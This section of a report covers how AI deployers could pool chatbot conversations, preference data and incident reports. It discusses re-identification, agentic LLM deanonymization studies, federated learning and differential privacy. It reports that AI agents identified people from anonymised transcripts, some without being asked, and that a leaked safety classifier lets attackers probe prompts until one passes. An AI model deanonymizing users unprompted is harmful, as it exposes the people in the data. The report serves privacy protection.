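In 2000 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated that 87% of Americans have a unique combination of ZIP code, sex and date of birth. Voter lists often give all three along with a name, so anyone with such a list could put names to medical records that included the same three details. In 2006 the internet company AOL published users' search histories with numbers in place of names, and reporters soon traced one history to a woman in Georgia. That same year, Netflix released film ratings for a contest, and two researchers matched some of the anonymous raters to public profiles on the film site IMDb.

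Each publisher had removed the names but left details that also appeared elsewhere next to a name. Such details may be harmless singly, but each one rules out most of the remaining candidates. Suppose a chatbot user in a country of 330 million people mentions four things over several conversations:

| Detail | Share of people | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|
| A job that 330,000 people hold | 1 in 1,000 | 330,000 |
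| A home city of 660,000 people | 1 in 500 | 660 |
| Being vegetarian | 1 in 20 | 33 |
| Having red hair | 1 in 50 | 0.66 |

After the fourth detail, fewer than one other person would match on average, and there is a 52% chance that nobody else does. A fifth detail shared by one person in 50 would raise that chance to 99%. These figures hold only if the details are independent. If vegetarians are unusually common in that city, for example, more people would match.

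Clinical trial data usually come as a table, so the people preparing them can measure the risk of re-identification. They decide which columns an outsider might know, such as age, sex and country, and count how many participants share each combination. If only two people share a combination, they can replace exact ages with ten-year bands so that more people share it. The k-anonymity rule requires at least k people to share every combination. If k is 10, an outsider who knows all those columns has at most a one-in-ten chance of picking the right record.

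Unlike a table, a conversation doesn't sort personal details into columns. A nurse can reveal her job by naming it, complaining about night shifts or pasting in a rota, and nobody can list in advance every detail that an outsider might recognise. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason why k-anonymity is so hard to apply to text.

Legal standards for de-identification differ. US health privacy law lets a hospital treat records as de-identified if it has removed 18 kinds of identifier, such as names, phone numbers and exact dates, and doesn't know that the remaining information could identify someone. Under the GDPR, a text is anonymous only if no one is reasonably likely to identify the person, given the cost, the time and the available technology. A text can therefore stop being anonymous simply because identification has become cheaper.

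### What AI agents can work out

Identification has become much cheaper. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews, with some identifying details removed, in which an AI system asked professionals about their use of AI. The system asked the 125 scientists among them to describe a recent project. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) selected 24 of the scientists' transcripts that mentioned published work and had an AI agent search the web for the publications. The agent found convincing matches for six, which Li checked by hand. Some of the matched publications were dissertations, which have a single author. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

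In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) ran their own agent on 33 of the same 125 transcripts, those in which scientists talked about their past research. It named 11 people, and the researchers rejected two because the transcripts contradicted those people's academic profiles. The remaining nine sometimes appear as "9 of 33" (27%), the success rate among those scientists, and sometimes as "9 of 125" (7%), a minimum for the whole group because the agent never tried the other 92. Both figures are uncertain because the researchers had no list of the interviewees' real names.

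*AGENTDOXX* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested all 1,250 interviews and found 43 matches (3.4%) that were consistent across repeated runs. The match rate was higher for scientists than for other workers.

Lermen and colleagues also ran a larger matching test in which they knew the correct answers. They took 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked them to accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, and removed names and links from the forum accounts. AI models then searched for each person among about 89,000 forum users. The system found 45% of the accounts when it was set to leave out less certain matches so that 99% of its answers would be right. A method adapted from the Netflix work found 0.1%.

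Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link their accounts publicly are probably easier to find than people who want to stay hidden. But at 90% accuracy, their system found 68% of the accounts among 1,000 candidates and still found 55% among 89,000. A pool could therefore grow a great deal without making its users much harder to find.

For *AGENTDOXX*, Wen and Li had an AI model write 822 interviews from public facts about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, so the researchers knew who each interviewee was. The best models identified 47% to 48% of the interviewees. Three open-weight models identified 15% to 28% without searching the web, using only what they had learned in training.

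Wen and Li then masked the names of people, places and organisations in 143 of the transcripts. At least one model still identified the interviewee in 85.3% of them. This figure measures how little masking helps people who are already exposed, not how many chatbot users are identifiable, because at least one model had identified each of the 143 interviewees before masking. All of these interviewees also had public web pages, and many were journalists, film-makers or company founders. The open-weight model Kimi K3 reached 85.3% by itself, so an attacker would need only one downloadable model and a search service.

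Ordinary chats have so far been harder to trace. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, had an AI model select 30 of 1,916 ChatGPT sessions that touched on private matters. After they masked names, email addresses and file paths, an agent with web access identified one person. They could confirm the match because the logs came from a group of at most 12 people. Most of the other conversations pointed only to a broad group. The agent did better with AOL's old search histories, identifying 10 people from 40 histories that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests.

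Ko and colleagues found that AI agents sometimes identify people without being asked. They built pairs of small tables, one anonymised, that had one person in common, and asked for ordinary analysis, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 46 of 60 cases (77%). An instruction to protect privacy cut this to about 7% and slightly reduced the quality of the analysis. A pool's own analysts could therefore expose someone by accident, so the pool should instruct their AI tools to protect privacy by default.

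### What users reveal without giving their names

WildChat's creators removed personal details with an automatic tool before publishing the conversations. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) ran a different tool over a sample and still found names or other identifiers in more than 70% of the queries. Many of the names may have belonged to characters in stories, so the figure may overstate the exposure. Almost 15% of the queries touched on sensitive subjects that such tools don't look for, including drug use and sexual preferences.

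For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories from consenting users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. An AI classifier marked 34.5% of the 1.24 million messages as containing personal information. The definition was broad because the classifier had to assume that users were asking about themselves unless they clearly said otherwise. More than half of the marked messages concerned work and education, habits, or mood, and only 1.5% revealed the user's age.

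Zaman and Garimella then removed the messages in which users described themselves outright and asked Llama 3.3, an open-weight model, to guess the age group, gender and country of 1,057 users. They scored the guesses with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of guesses that were right with the share of real cases the model found.

| | Llama 3.3 | Always guessing the most common answer |
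|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Age group | 0.51 | 0.23 |

When the model guessed a user's country or gender correctly, it typically needed only the first 5% of their messages. The country score may be too high, because Zaman and Garimella describe their filtering inconsistently and may not have removed place names before asking for guesses. Many of the Brazilians could also be placed by their use of Portuguese. Knowing someone's country adds one more row to a table like the one above, though it is still far from knowing their name.

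Llama 3.3's errors tended to follow stereotypes. It failed to identify half of the women as women, usually because they had asked about technical subjects. It misidentified about a quarter of the Nigerians and half of the Pakistanis, often as Americans or Britons, and cited their fluent English or technical skill as evidence. It placed none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age group. People who fit the model's stereotypes are therefore easier to profile, and others may be given a false profile.

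Identifying the wrong person can also do harm. In *AGENTDOXX*, when the right name appeared in the search results but the model answered wrong, it named someone else 82% of the time. If someone used a model to try to identify the suicidal user in a report, a stranger could be linked to the conversation.

### Stronger rewriting and its cost

Wen and Li tested several treatments on their 143 transcripts. The table gives the average success rate of 12 model configurations.

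| Treatment | Characters changed | Interviewees identified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Names masked | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Names masked, then text paraphrased | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Revealing passages removed | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| True details replaced with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

A small model trained on records of earlier attacks chose the revealing passages. This worked much better than masking because people could be identified from combinations of ordinary phrases, such as a role, a kind of project and a number of years. False details worked about as well on average, but at least one model still identified 99 of the 143 people. Some models detected that the false details contradicted the rest and treated them as transcription errors.

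Telling the searching model to respect privacy lowered the average further, to 21.6%. The instruction would not protect a published dataset, because an attacker would leave it out.

Rewriting also removes information that users of the data need. Xin and colleagues measured this loss with medical exam questions that each began with a patient description. They also tested how often someone who knew three facts from a description could find the right record.

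| Version of the description | Exam questions answered correctly | Right record found |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 69% | 92% |
| After a commercial tool removed identifiers | 67% | 79% |
| After GPT-4o repeatedly rewrote it to hide personal attributes | 62% | 54% |
| No description | 44% | – |

The strongest rewriting in the table removed more than a quarter of the description's value for answering questions, and an informed outsider could still find over half of the records. Xin and colleagues also generated artificial descriptions with differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the result. These protected patients far better, but the model answered only about 42% of the questions correctly, slightly fewer than with no description at all. The artificial text came from GPT-2, a very old model, so a newer one might lose less.

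*Anonymous-by-Construction* (2026) is more optimistic. In its method, a model on the data holder's own machines replaces sensitive details with invented ones. The method had a recall of 0.99 on the paper's privacy test, and the rewritten text was almost as useful for fine-tuning as the original. But catching the details a tool looks for is easier than stopping an agent from identifying someone by searching the web for unusual combinations of details. *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (2026) proposes adjusting the rewriting to each task, which requires a small set of labelled examples for each one. A pool could use this to prepare one version of a conversation for studying failures and another for training.

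Preference data has a further problem, because the user judged the original text. Suppose a pregnant user asks about a painkiller and prefers the answer that warns her against it. If the rewriting removes any mention of her pregnancy, the preferred answer looks overcautious, and a reward model trained on the pair would learn to favour needless warnings. Someone would have to judge the rewritten pair, and the pool would lose the benefit of a human judgement already given for free.

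Rewriting can also ruin a red-team record, since some attacks depend on their exact wording, but red-team records need the least rewriting. When a tester poses as a bank's auditor, for example, most of the personal details are invented, so the main things to remove are the tester's name and any real customer data that the model disclosed.

### Telling people that redaction can fail

Li reported the matches to Anthropic a day after it released the interviews, and suggested taking the dataset down and asking the participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts published, and that it had advised them to leave out identifying information if they wanted anonymity. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". An Anthropic spokesperson added in Northeastern University's *Anthropic's 'anonymous' interviews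 cracked by professor with an LLM* that the company follows rigorous de-identification protocols in research where people expect anonymity.

This is a reasonable defence if the participants understood what they were agreeing to, but some may not have. The AI interviewer told the general workforce group that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you", which sounds like a promise of anonymity. Some of the scientists had also implied criticism of colleagues, who were not covered by the scientists' consent, or described uses of AI that their institutions might forbid.

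A pool's consent form should therefore state that removing names does not make a conversation anonymous, and that someone who knows the user, or a patient stranger with an AI agent, may recognise them. Fewer people would probably volunteer, but the pool would have a much better answer than Anthropic's if somebody later identified a volunteer.

### Single preference pairs and full histories

A preference pair may contain nothing more personal than a question about why the sky is blue. But a full history can contain hundreds of prompts, whose details can together identify the user. Lermen and colleagues split film fans' Reddit comments into two sets and tried to match users across them. At 90% accuracy, they matched 3% of the people who had mentioned only one film in both sets and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A dataset of 100,000 pairs would therefore be much safer to share if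 it held one short pair from each of 100,000 users than if it held 100 pairs from each of 1,000 users.

Even a single prompt can reveal personal details if it contains a CV, a visa application or a letter to a landlord. Long prompts need particular scrutiny, and a deployer could leave out any that contain pasted documents. Long conversations are also riskier, because a chatbot's follow-up questions draw out details that the user would not have volunteered.

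Splitting a user's history into separate records doesn't fully prevent someone from linking them either. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, tested whether someone who already held a user's earlier conversations could recognise new, anonymous ones. They recognised at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of about 30 users of coding assistants, and for up to about 10% of users in WildChat. At those settings, they also falsely recognised up to 10% of people whose earlier conversations they did not have. Rewriting the text did little to prevent recognition.

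Pool members would be unusually well placed to re-identify people in shared conversations, because each already holds histories linked to its own users' accounts. A company could recognise one of its customers in a rival's contribution and learn what that person had asked elsewhere. Banning re-identification in the members' agreement is therefore as necessary as protecting the data from outsiders.

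Some of the context that makes a record useful also makes it riskier to share. If the system prompt shows that the chatbot belongs to a clinic with 50,000 patients, someone trying to identify a user can start with 50,000 people instead of 330 million. Two details, one shared by one person in 500 and the other by one in 200, would then narrow the 50,000 to an average of half a person. The pool could replace the system prompt with a summary of its rules, such as "may discuss doses with patients", but this would lose the exact wording.

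Rater codes create a similar conflict. Analysts need them to correct for people who rate harshly, and users need a code to withdraw their records, but if the same code appears on all of a person's records, anyone with the data can link the separate pairs back into a history. The deployer could make the correction before sharing the data and keep the list that connects codes to records private.

*The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026), a study that includes private commercial chat logs, published only aggregate results. It argues that those who govern such logs must rely on access control and on keeping less data, because superficial redaction is not enough. A pool should start with the same two measures, given how poorly masking performed against AI agents. De-identification is still worth doing, since it stops casual readers from recognising people and reduces the damage from a leak, but it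 does not make conversations safe to publish.

### Companies in incident reports

An incident report may name no users and still reveal which company it came from. Researchers have tested re-identification on interviews, forum posts and chats, but apparently not on incident reports, so the risk can only be estimated by reasoning. Companies are easier to single out than people because there are far fewer of them. If a pool has twenty members and publishes their names, a detail that fits one member in four and another that fits one in five leave a single candidate. A description like "a healthcare deployer whose agent books appointments" might be enough to identify the company.

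Press coverage makes it easier to identify the company behind an anonymous report. If a newspaper has reported that a chatbot gave a patient the wrong dose in March, anyone can match the article to a report with the same month and error. The report may also include details that weren't in the article, such as that staff had ignored two earlier warnings. Knowing the company also greatly narrows down who could be the patient, or the employee who approved the agent's action.

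The conversation attached to a report can also reveal business secrets. In WildChat, Mireshghallah and colleagues found messages about negotiated prices and code that still contained what looked like working access tokens for online services. Tools that search for personal details may miss a confidential price, so a deployer would need a second check by someone who knows which facts are commercially sensitive.

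A pool could generalise the reports by giving the quarter instead of the date and the type of tool instead of its name. It could also borrow from k-anonymity and publish a category of incident only after at least five members had reported it. But that rule would hold back public warnings about the rarest failures. The pool would have to send those warnings privately to its members first, and accept that some members will guess where the incidents happened.

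## Can deployers learn together without handing over raw records?

Removing names does not make conversations safe to publish, so deployers may prefer to keep their records and exchange something less revealing. They can do this in four main ways.

| Design | What leaves each deployer | What the other members get |
|---|---|---|
| Queries sent to the data | Counts and other summaries | Combined summaries |
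| Secure workspace | An encrypted copy of the records, sent to one guarded place | Tables that a reviewer has checked |
| Federated learning | Model updates, round after round, and the number of records | A shared model |
| Derived products | A finished reward model, safety classifier or artificial dataset | The same product |

### Queries sent to the data

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) monitors the safety of medical products through a network called Sentinel. Its members are healthcare organisations with billing and health records, and each keeps its own data and controls who can access it, according to Sentinel Initiative's *How Sentinel Works*. Members first convert their records to a common format and check the quality of the data. A central office then sends out a program, which each member runs behind its own firewall before returning the results. *Transparency, reproducibility,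 and replicability of pharmacoepidemiology studies in a distributed network environment* describes a set of pre-tested programs with adjustable settings, so the office doesn't have to write new code for every question.

Members usually send totals, but the Sentinel Initiative's *Principles & Policies* allows them to send information about individuals, without names or other direct identifiers, if a question requires it. The office normally does not tell the FDA which member a result came from, and it needs every participating member's permission to reuse data for another purpose.

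A pool of deployers could use this method to measure how often agents log in with passwords that nobody gave them. Each deployer would return the number of such logins and the number of tasks, broken down by model version. The two-stage preference analysis described earlier would also work, since it needs only two numbers from each deployer.

Chat logs are harder to query than medical records, which have standard codes for diagnoses and drugs, so the program would have to include a classifier to label every conversation. Suppose a failure occurs once in 50,000 conversations and the classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000. In a million conversations, it would flag at most 20 real failures and about 1,000 harmless conversations. Each deployer's staff would therefore have to read the flagged conversations before reporting a count.

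Totals can also expose people. Suppose one query shows that a company's assistant had 12 conversations about pregnancy, and a second query that leaves out the legal department returns 11. Somebody in the legal department must have asked about pregnancy, and if only two people work there, their colleagues may guess who. A rule against releasing counts below ten would not prevent this. To catch it, the office would have to compare each new query with earlier ones.

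### Secure workspaces

Counts don't show why an agent overstepped, so someone eventually has to read the logs. Each deployer can upload an encrypted copy of the relevant records to a secure workspace like those clinical trial platforms use. An approved analyst works on the records through a remote desktop that has no internet access and doesn't allow downloads. A reviewer then checks the resulting tables for anything that could identify a person or company before releasing them.

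The deployers have to trust whoever runs the workspace, but hardware can reduce the trust required. Some processors encrypt a program's memory so that the company hosting the computer can't read it, and produce a signed fingerprint of the running program. A deployer can check the fingerprint before it releases the key to its data. This protects the data from the host, but doesn't stop an approved program from revealing too much in its results. A reviewer can check for this when the result is a table of twenty numbers, but not by reading billions of model weights to see which conversations they contain.

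### One round of federated learning

In federated learning, deployers train a shared model by exchanging model updates while the raw data stay where they are. Suppose a hospital, a bank and a tutoring app want a common reward model. A coordinator sends each of them the current version. Each trains it for a few steps on its own preference data, then returns the changed parameters and the number of comparisons it used. The coordinator averages the three versions and sends out the result for the next round. The usual rule, FedAvg, gives more weight to deployers with more data:

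θ_new = Σ w_i θ_i, where w_i = n_i / Σ n_j

θ_i denotes deployer i's parameters after local training, and n_i is its number of comparisons. For example, one parameter is the extra score that a cautious answer receives, which starts the round at 0.50.

| | Comparisons | Weight | Value after local training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 6,000 | 0.6 | 0.80 |
| Bank | 3,000 | 0.3 | 0.40 |
| Tutoring app | 1,000 | 0.1 | −0.20 |

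The new value is 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.1 × (−0.20) = 0.58. The bank's and the tutoring app's users both wanted less caution than before, but the shared model is now more cautious. With equal weights, the value would have fallen to 0.33. Federated learning keeps records private from other members, but it does not by itself resolve differences between deployers' users.

A real model requires this calculation for every parameter, which can mean a lot of traffic. Jiang, Liu and Sarkar (2026), in *Vision Paper*, estimate that a full update for a 70-billion-parameter model is about 280 gigabytes per deployer per round. Deployers would normally train only a small add-on to the model, called an adapter. For a 7-billion-parameter model, that reduces the upload to about 670 megabytes.

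Direct preference optimisation adds a further complication because it measures each change against a reference copy of the model. If deployers use different reference copies, they are training towards different goals and their updates can cancel out. Jiang, Liu and Sarkar tested this with five simulated clients (the participants that hold data), 120 comparisons and a tiny model. Training on all the data in one place reduced the loss, a measure of error, to about 0.42. Federated training reached 0.62 when the coordinator regularly gave everyone the same new reference copy. Without that step, the loss stayed at around 0.69, which is the loss of a model that has learned no preferences. The experiment is far too small to predict the gap for a real chatbot, but it suggests that federated training works less well than training on pooled data.

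### Results from simulated clients

Three larger sets of experiments have applied federated learning to preference data, but none involved real organisations. In each, researchers divided a public dataset among simulated clients.

In *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) had the clients train a selector, a model that picks the better of two answers. The server then generated pairs of answers to its own prompts, used the selector to choose between them, and trained the chatbot on those choices. For a summarising task, each of the 53 clients corresponded to a real annotator. For question answering, they split Reddit questions among 200 artificial clients.

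*FedRLHF* (Fan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) lets each client adjust its own rewards. The paper tests this on a film recommender, using ten people's real ratings but simulated feedback, and on GPT-2, which five imaginary review sites train to write positive reviews. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) deals with conflicting preferences. Half of its clients had only helpfulness comparisons, and the other half had only harmlessness comparisons. The method infers a short numerical profile of each client's preferences, which the selector takes into account.

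| Task | Simulated clients | Model trained | Baseline | Federated result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: wins against human-written ones | 53 | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 77% before training; 77% with federated DPO | 92% |
| Questions: wins against GPT-4 | 200 | Llama 2, 7 billion | 4.8% before training; 5.0% with federated DPO | 5.6% |
| Predicting high film ratings | 10 | Small recommender network | 63% accuracy at the start | 78% |
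| Positive film reviews | 5 | GPT-2 | Training on all data in one place | Similar reward, slightly higher later on |
| Helpful and harmless answers: wins against an untrained model | 100 | Gemma, 2 billion | 43% helpful, 76% harmless with one shared set of preferences | 60% helpful, 92% harmless |

The results for summaries and questions are the best of several versions. Wu and colleagues did not train a model on all the clients' data in one place, so their results show that federated preferences can improve a chatbot, but not how much worse federation performs than centralized training. Fan and colleagues made that comparison for the film reviews, but they used a single random seed and a sentiment classifier in place of human feedback.

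Wu and colleagues also tried grouping similar clients and letting three or five selectors vote. A single selector usually did better on summaries, perhaps because those annotators had been meeting to agree on standards. Voting worked better for Llama 2 on the Reddit questions, where preferences varied more. Deployers are probably more like the Reddit case.

In the experiments by Koo and colleagues, Gemma's win rate for helpfulness fell from 73% with 10 clients to 60% with 100, as each client had less data. The drop would be smaller for a pool of twenty deployers with thousands of ratings each. In a separate test, the method also worked for clients that had taken no part in training, winning 63% of helpfulness comparisons for them and 65% for the original clients.

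### What an update gives away

A deployer calculates each update from its records, so the update can reveal some of what they contain. For example, suppose the deployers train the part of the model that stores a set of numbers for each word. With simple training methods, only the entries for words in the deployer's data change, so an update could show that a bank's customers had typed the name of a rare disease. Updates based on a handful of conversations reveal the most. The profiles in the work by Koo and colleagues are a more obvious leak, because each client sends 64 numbers that summarise its preferences and the server passes them on to other clients. A company may not want its rivals to have that summary.

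Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the coordinator. The hospital might add a secret random number to its update while the bank subtracts the same number from its own. The random numbers cancel out in the total, so the coordinator can calculate the average without seeing either update. The average and the finished model may still reveal something about the underlying data.

Keeping the records private also prevents anyone else from checking them. If the hospital's software has recorded the losing answer as the winner, the coordinator sees at most an odd update, and secure aggregation hides even that. Jiang, Liu and Sarkar point out that an attacker's update can look just like one from an honest group with unusual views.

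They also describe federated learning with added privacy protection as "architecturally compliant" with data protection law, which overstates the case. The hospital is still using patients' conversations for a new purpose, so it needs a legal basis for that even if no conversation leaves its systems.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a result can reveal about any one record. A procedure M, such as counting or training with some random noise added, is differentially private if

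Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and every set of possible results S. Smaller values of ε (epsilon) mean stronger privacy. δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions, often less than one divided by the number of records.

If ε is 1, exp(ε) is about 2.72. Leaving δ aside, no result can be more than 2.72 times as likely with a person's record as without it. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the record was in the data could become at most 73% sure after seeing the result. At an ε of 16, the limit is almost nine million times, which guarantees almost no privacy, although attacks in practice may fall far short of it. The ε values of separate queries on the same data can also add up, so ten queries with an ε of 1 each could have a combined ε of 10.

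The protection depends on what counts as one record. Suppose twenty deployers contribute 500 ratings each, no user has given more than 50, and the pool wants to publish the share of ratings that favour caution. A standard method adds noise in proportion to the largest change that one protected unit could cause. With an ε of 1, the noise would be:

| Protected unit | Largest change it could cause | Typical noise (standard deviation) |
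|---|---|---|
| One rating | 0.01 percentage points | 0.014 points |
| One user | 0.5 points | 0.7 points |
| One deployer | 5 points | 7 points |

Protecting single messages or ratings barely reduces accuracy here, but it protects regular users only weakly. If a user has 50 ratings in the pool, an ε of 1 for each could amount to an ε of 50 for the user. A pool that promises people privacy should therefore protect all of a user's records together. Protecting a whole deployer, so that nobody could tell whether the hospital took part, would make the results of a twenty-member pool very inaccurate. Contracts and secure aggregation are probably better ways to protect companies.

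### What the noise costs in quality

Training needs much more noise than publishing one average, because the noise has to cover a very large number of parameters. The standard method caps each record's influence on an update and then adds random noise. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. The paper also tested methods that protect only the annotator's choice and treat the prompt and both answers as public. One of these flips some choices at random, keeping the true choice 73% of the time at an ε of 1. The paper's own method, PrivDPO, instead rescales each comparison's effect on training by a random factor, chosen so that the average effect stays the same.

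| What the method protects | ε | Test comparisons ranked as annotators did |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 64.8% |
| The whole record, standard method | 16 | 55% |
| The choice, by random flips | 1 | 60.3% |
| The choice, by PrivDPO | 1 | 63.6% |
| The choice, by PrivDPO | 0.5 | 59.4% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the standard method lost about two-thirds of what the model could have learned, even with very weak privacy. It also took six times as long. PrivDPO lost little at an ε of 1. At an ε of 0.5, GPT-4.1 chose the PrivDPO model's answers over the non-private model's in 40% to 49% of comparisons, depending on the model.

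The small loss applies to paid annotators who judge invented prompts. A deployer's users write their own prompts, and PrivDPO does not protect those prompts, which are usually more sensitive than the choice between two answers. It also does not protect a user who gives many ratings, a problem that Jiang, Xiao and colleagues leave to future work.

Users who don't trust the deployer or coordinator could have their own devices add the noise (local differential privacy). Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Aware Differentially Private Release of Listwise Preferences for LLM Alignment*, studied this for users who rank several answers to a prompt. Releasing a full ranking would require a lot of noise, so the device releases only which answers are in the better half. The noise mostly mislabels answers near the middle of the ranking, so the best and worst usually keep their correct labels. Training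 on these labels produced better models than training on randomly flipped labels at the same ε. But the guarantee covers only the position of one answer in one ranking, which is even less than a whole message.

The noise added for differential privacy is especially damaging to evidence of rare failures, because it is meant to hide the influence of individual records and a rare failure produces only a few. Suppose twenty deployers together see four cases of a failure in a month. If each case counts as one record and ε is 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.4, so the published figure would usually fall between two and six. If the pool tracked 200 kinds of failure, about two that had not occurred would appear to have four or more cases. If one user could be behind ten cases, protecting that user would require a standard deviation of 14, and the four real cases would be indistinguishable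 from noise.

### Sharing finished products

Federated averaging only works if everyone trains the same model. The thousandth parameter of a Llama model doesn't correspond to the thousandth parameter of a Qwen model, so averaging them would produce nonsense. Deployers with different chatbots could still train one small selector together and each use it to improve their own chatbot, because the selector works on text. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, a selector built on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters raised Gemma's win rate on summarising from 67% to 87% and Llama 2's from 77% to 90%.

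A deployer could also train a reward model alone and share it once, without repeated rounds of joint training. Scores from separate reward models have no common scale, so for each pair of answers, the pool should count how many models score each answer higher rather than average the scores. Deployers could share safety classifiers the same way, but an attacker who obtains a copy can privately test prompts on it until one gets through.

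Synthetic data can be reused in any number of later models without further loss of privacy. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (Gao and Yang, 2026) sorts private comparisons into about five groups with similar preferences and trains a small, noisy reward model for each group. For each public prompt, a separate language model writes several answers, and the method picks one of the reward models at random, with larger groups more likely to be chosen. The answers that this reward model scores highest and lowest become a new preference pair, which contains no user's prompt.

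They trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on such pairs and had GPT-4o compare its answers with the ones annotators had preferred in HH-RLHF. The model won 56.5% of the time at an ε of 2 and 57.5% with no privacy noise. Training on the real comparisons, without noise, gave 38.7%. Much of that advantage probably came from the model that wrote the synthetic answers. In another test, a newer Qwen model won 87% of comparisons after training on answers from another model in the same family, 59% after training on the real data, and 52% after training on answers from Llama 3. Gao and Yang report that their method still beat private training on real data when both used the same prompts or the same answer-writing model.

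They also tested how well an attacker could tell whether a comparison had been in the private data. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the attack scored 74 against the newer Qwen model trained on real data, 70 when that training was differentially private with an ε of 4, and 51 when the model was trained on synthetic data. But the method discards groups with too few records, so if a crisis helpline's users have unusual preferences, the synthetic data may leave them out.

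### Choosing a design for each kind of data

Preference data suits federated learning best, because it is plentiful and developers want the general pattern more than any single rating. Deployers could train a small shared selector, using secure aggregation and adding noise to protect each user. Those without the staff or hardware for hundreds of training rounds could instead answer queries about their users' preferences. Synthetic data would be a reasonable substitute where deployers need data they can keep and reuse, provided they check how well it represents small groups.

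Red-team data needs a secure workspace. Researchers have to see an attack's exact wording to understand it, and adding enough noise to hide any single attack would defeat the purpose of collecting the data. Researchers could use the workspace to train a safety classifier for all the members. They could run the classifier as a service where possible, so that attackers cannot easily obtain a copy.

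For incident reports, monthly queries can collect counts and usage totals, and a workspace can hold the few full logs that explain them. Vetted analysts should see exact counts, because noise could hide the failures they are looking for. They could use these counts to decide which members to warn, and the pool could add noise only to the figures it publishes.

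## How would a pool detect poor or malicious contributions?

A bank that joins a pool would train its chatbot partly on the judgements of other companies' users. Some of those users will have clicked carelessly, and others will have sincerely preferred an answer that was bad for them. Somebody could plant false records on purpose.

Careless errors matter less as a pool grows. If 60% of users pick the better of two answers and the rest err independently, the majority of 100 ratings is right about 97% of the time. But if 60% of users prefer a flattering wrong answer, the majority is wrong about 97% of the time. The pool's operators therefore have to find out which kind of error they have before they collect more data.

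### Noisy feedback

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled the feedback in users' follow-up messages in 109 conversations from WildChat and Chatbot Arena. Two of the three researchers separately labelled about half of the conversations and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Their agreement was 0.74 on whether a message contained praise, a complaint or neither, and 0.60 when they also had to identify the type of complaint.

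People can therefore recognise this feedback fairly reliably, but GPT-4o-mini could not. It found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Newer models probably do better, but a pool would need to measure the errors of whatever model it used.

Liu, Zhang and Choi then tested whether complaints help in training. GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers to users' prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned two small open-weight models on 20,000 of them at a time. They tested the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-part questions, and WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests. These are the results for WildChat data:

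| Training answers | MT-Bench: Vicuna | MT-Bench: Mistral | WildBench: Vicuna | WildBench: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to prompts that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Answers rewritten to address the complaints | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Of the three approaches, using the content of the complaints gave the best results on the short questions but the worst on the complex ones. This may be because a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes follows clear instructions less closely.

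Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the AI judges that grade such experiments. They inserted errors into 2,000 good answers, for example by swapping cause and effect, and asked models to repair them with and without a simulated user's feedback. They also used 1,000 real complaints from ShareLM. Gemini 3 Flash resolved 89% of the real complaints with the feedback and 70% without it. A smaller Qwen model resolved 53% with it and 26% without.

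They then looked at cases where only the repair that used feedback had worked. For the inserted errors, a stronger Gemini model acting as judge preferred the working repair in 81% of Qwen's cases but only 55% of Gemini 3 Flash's. For the real complaints, the figures were 54% and 34%, but these are less certain because an AI model also decided which repairs had worked, and it agreed only weakly with a human check (a kappa of 0.24, against 0.81 for the inserted errors). Even so, a pool that used an AI judge to filter its records might discard the corrections that only users can supply.

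Much feedback is also personal. An AI model classified only 48% of the real complaints as applying to everyone who might ask the same question, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of its classifications. For example, someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan is stating a preference rather than pointing out a mistake. Carefully filtered feedback can still be useful. The reward model that Peng and colleagues trained on users' reactions in WildChat matched or beat conventional reward models.

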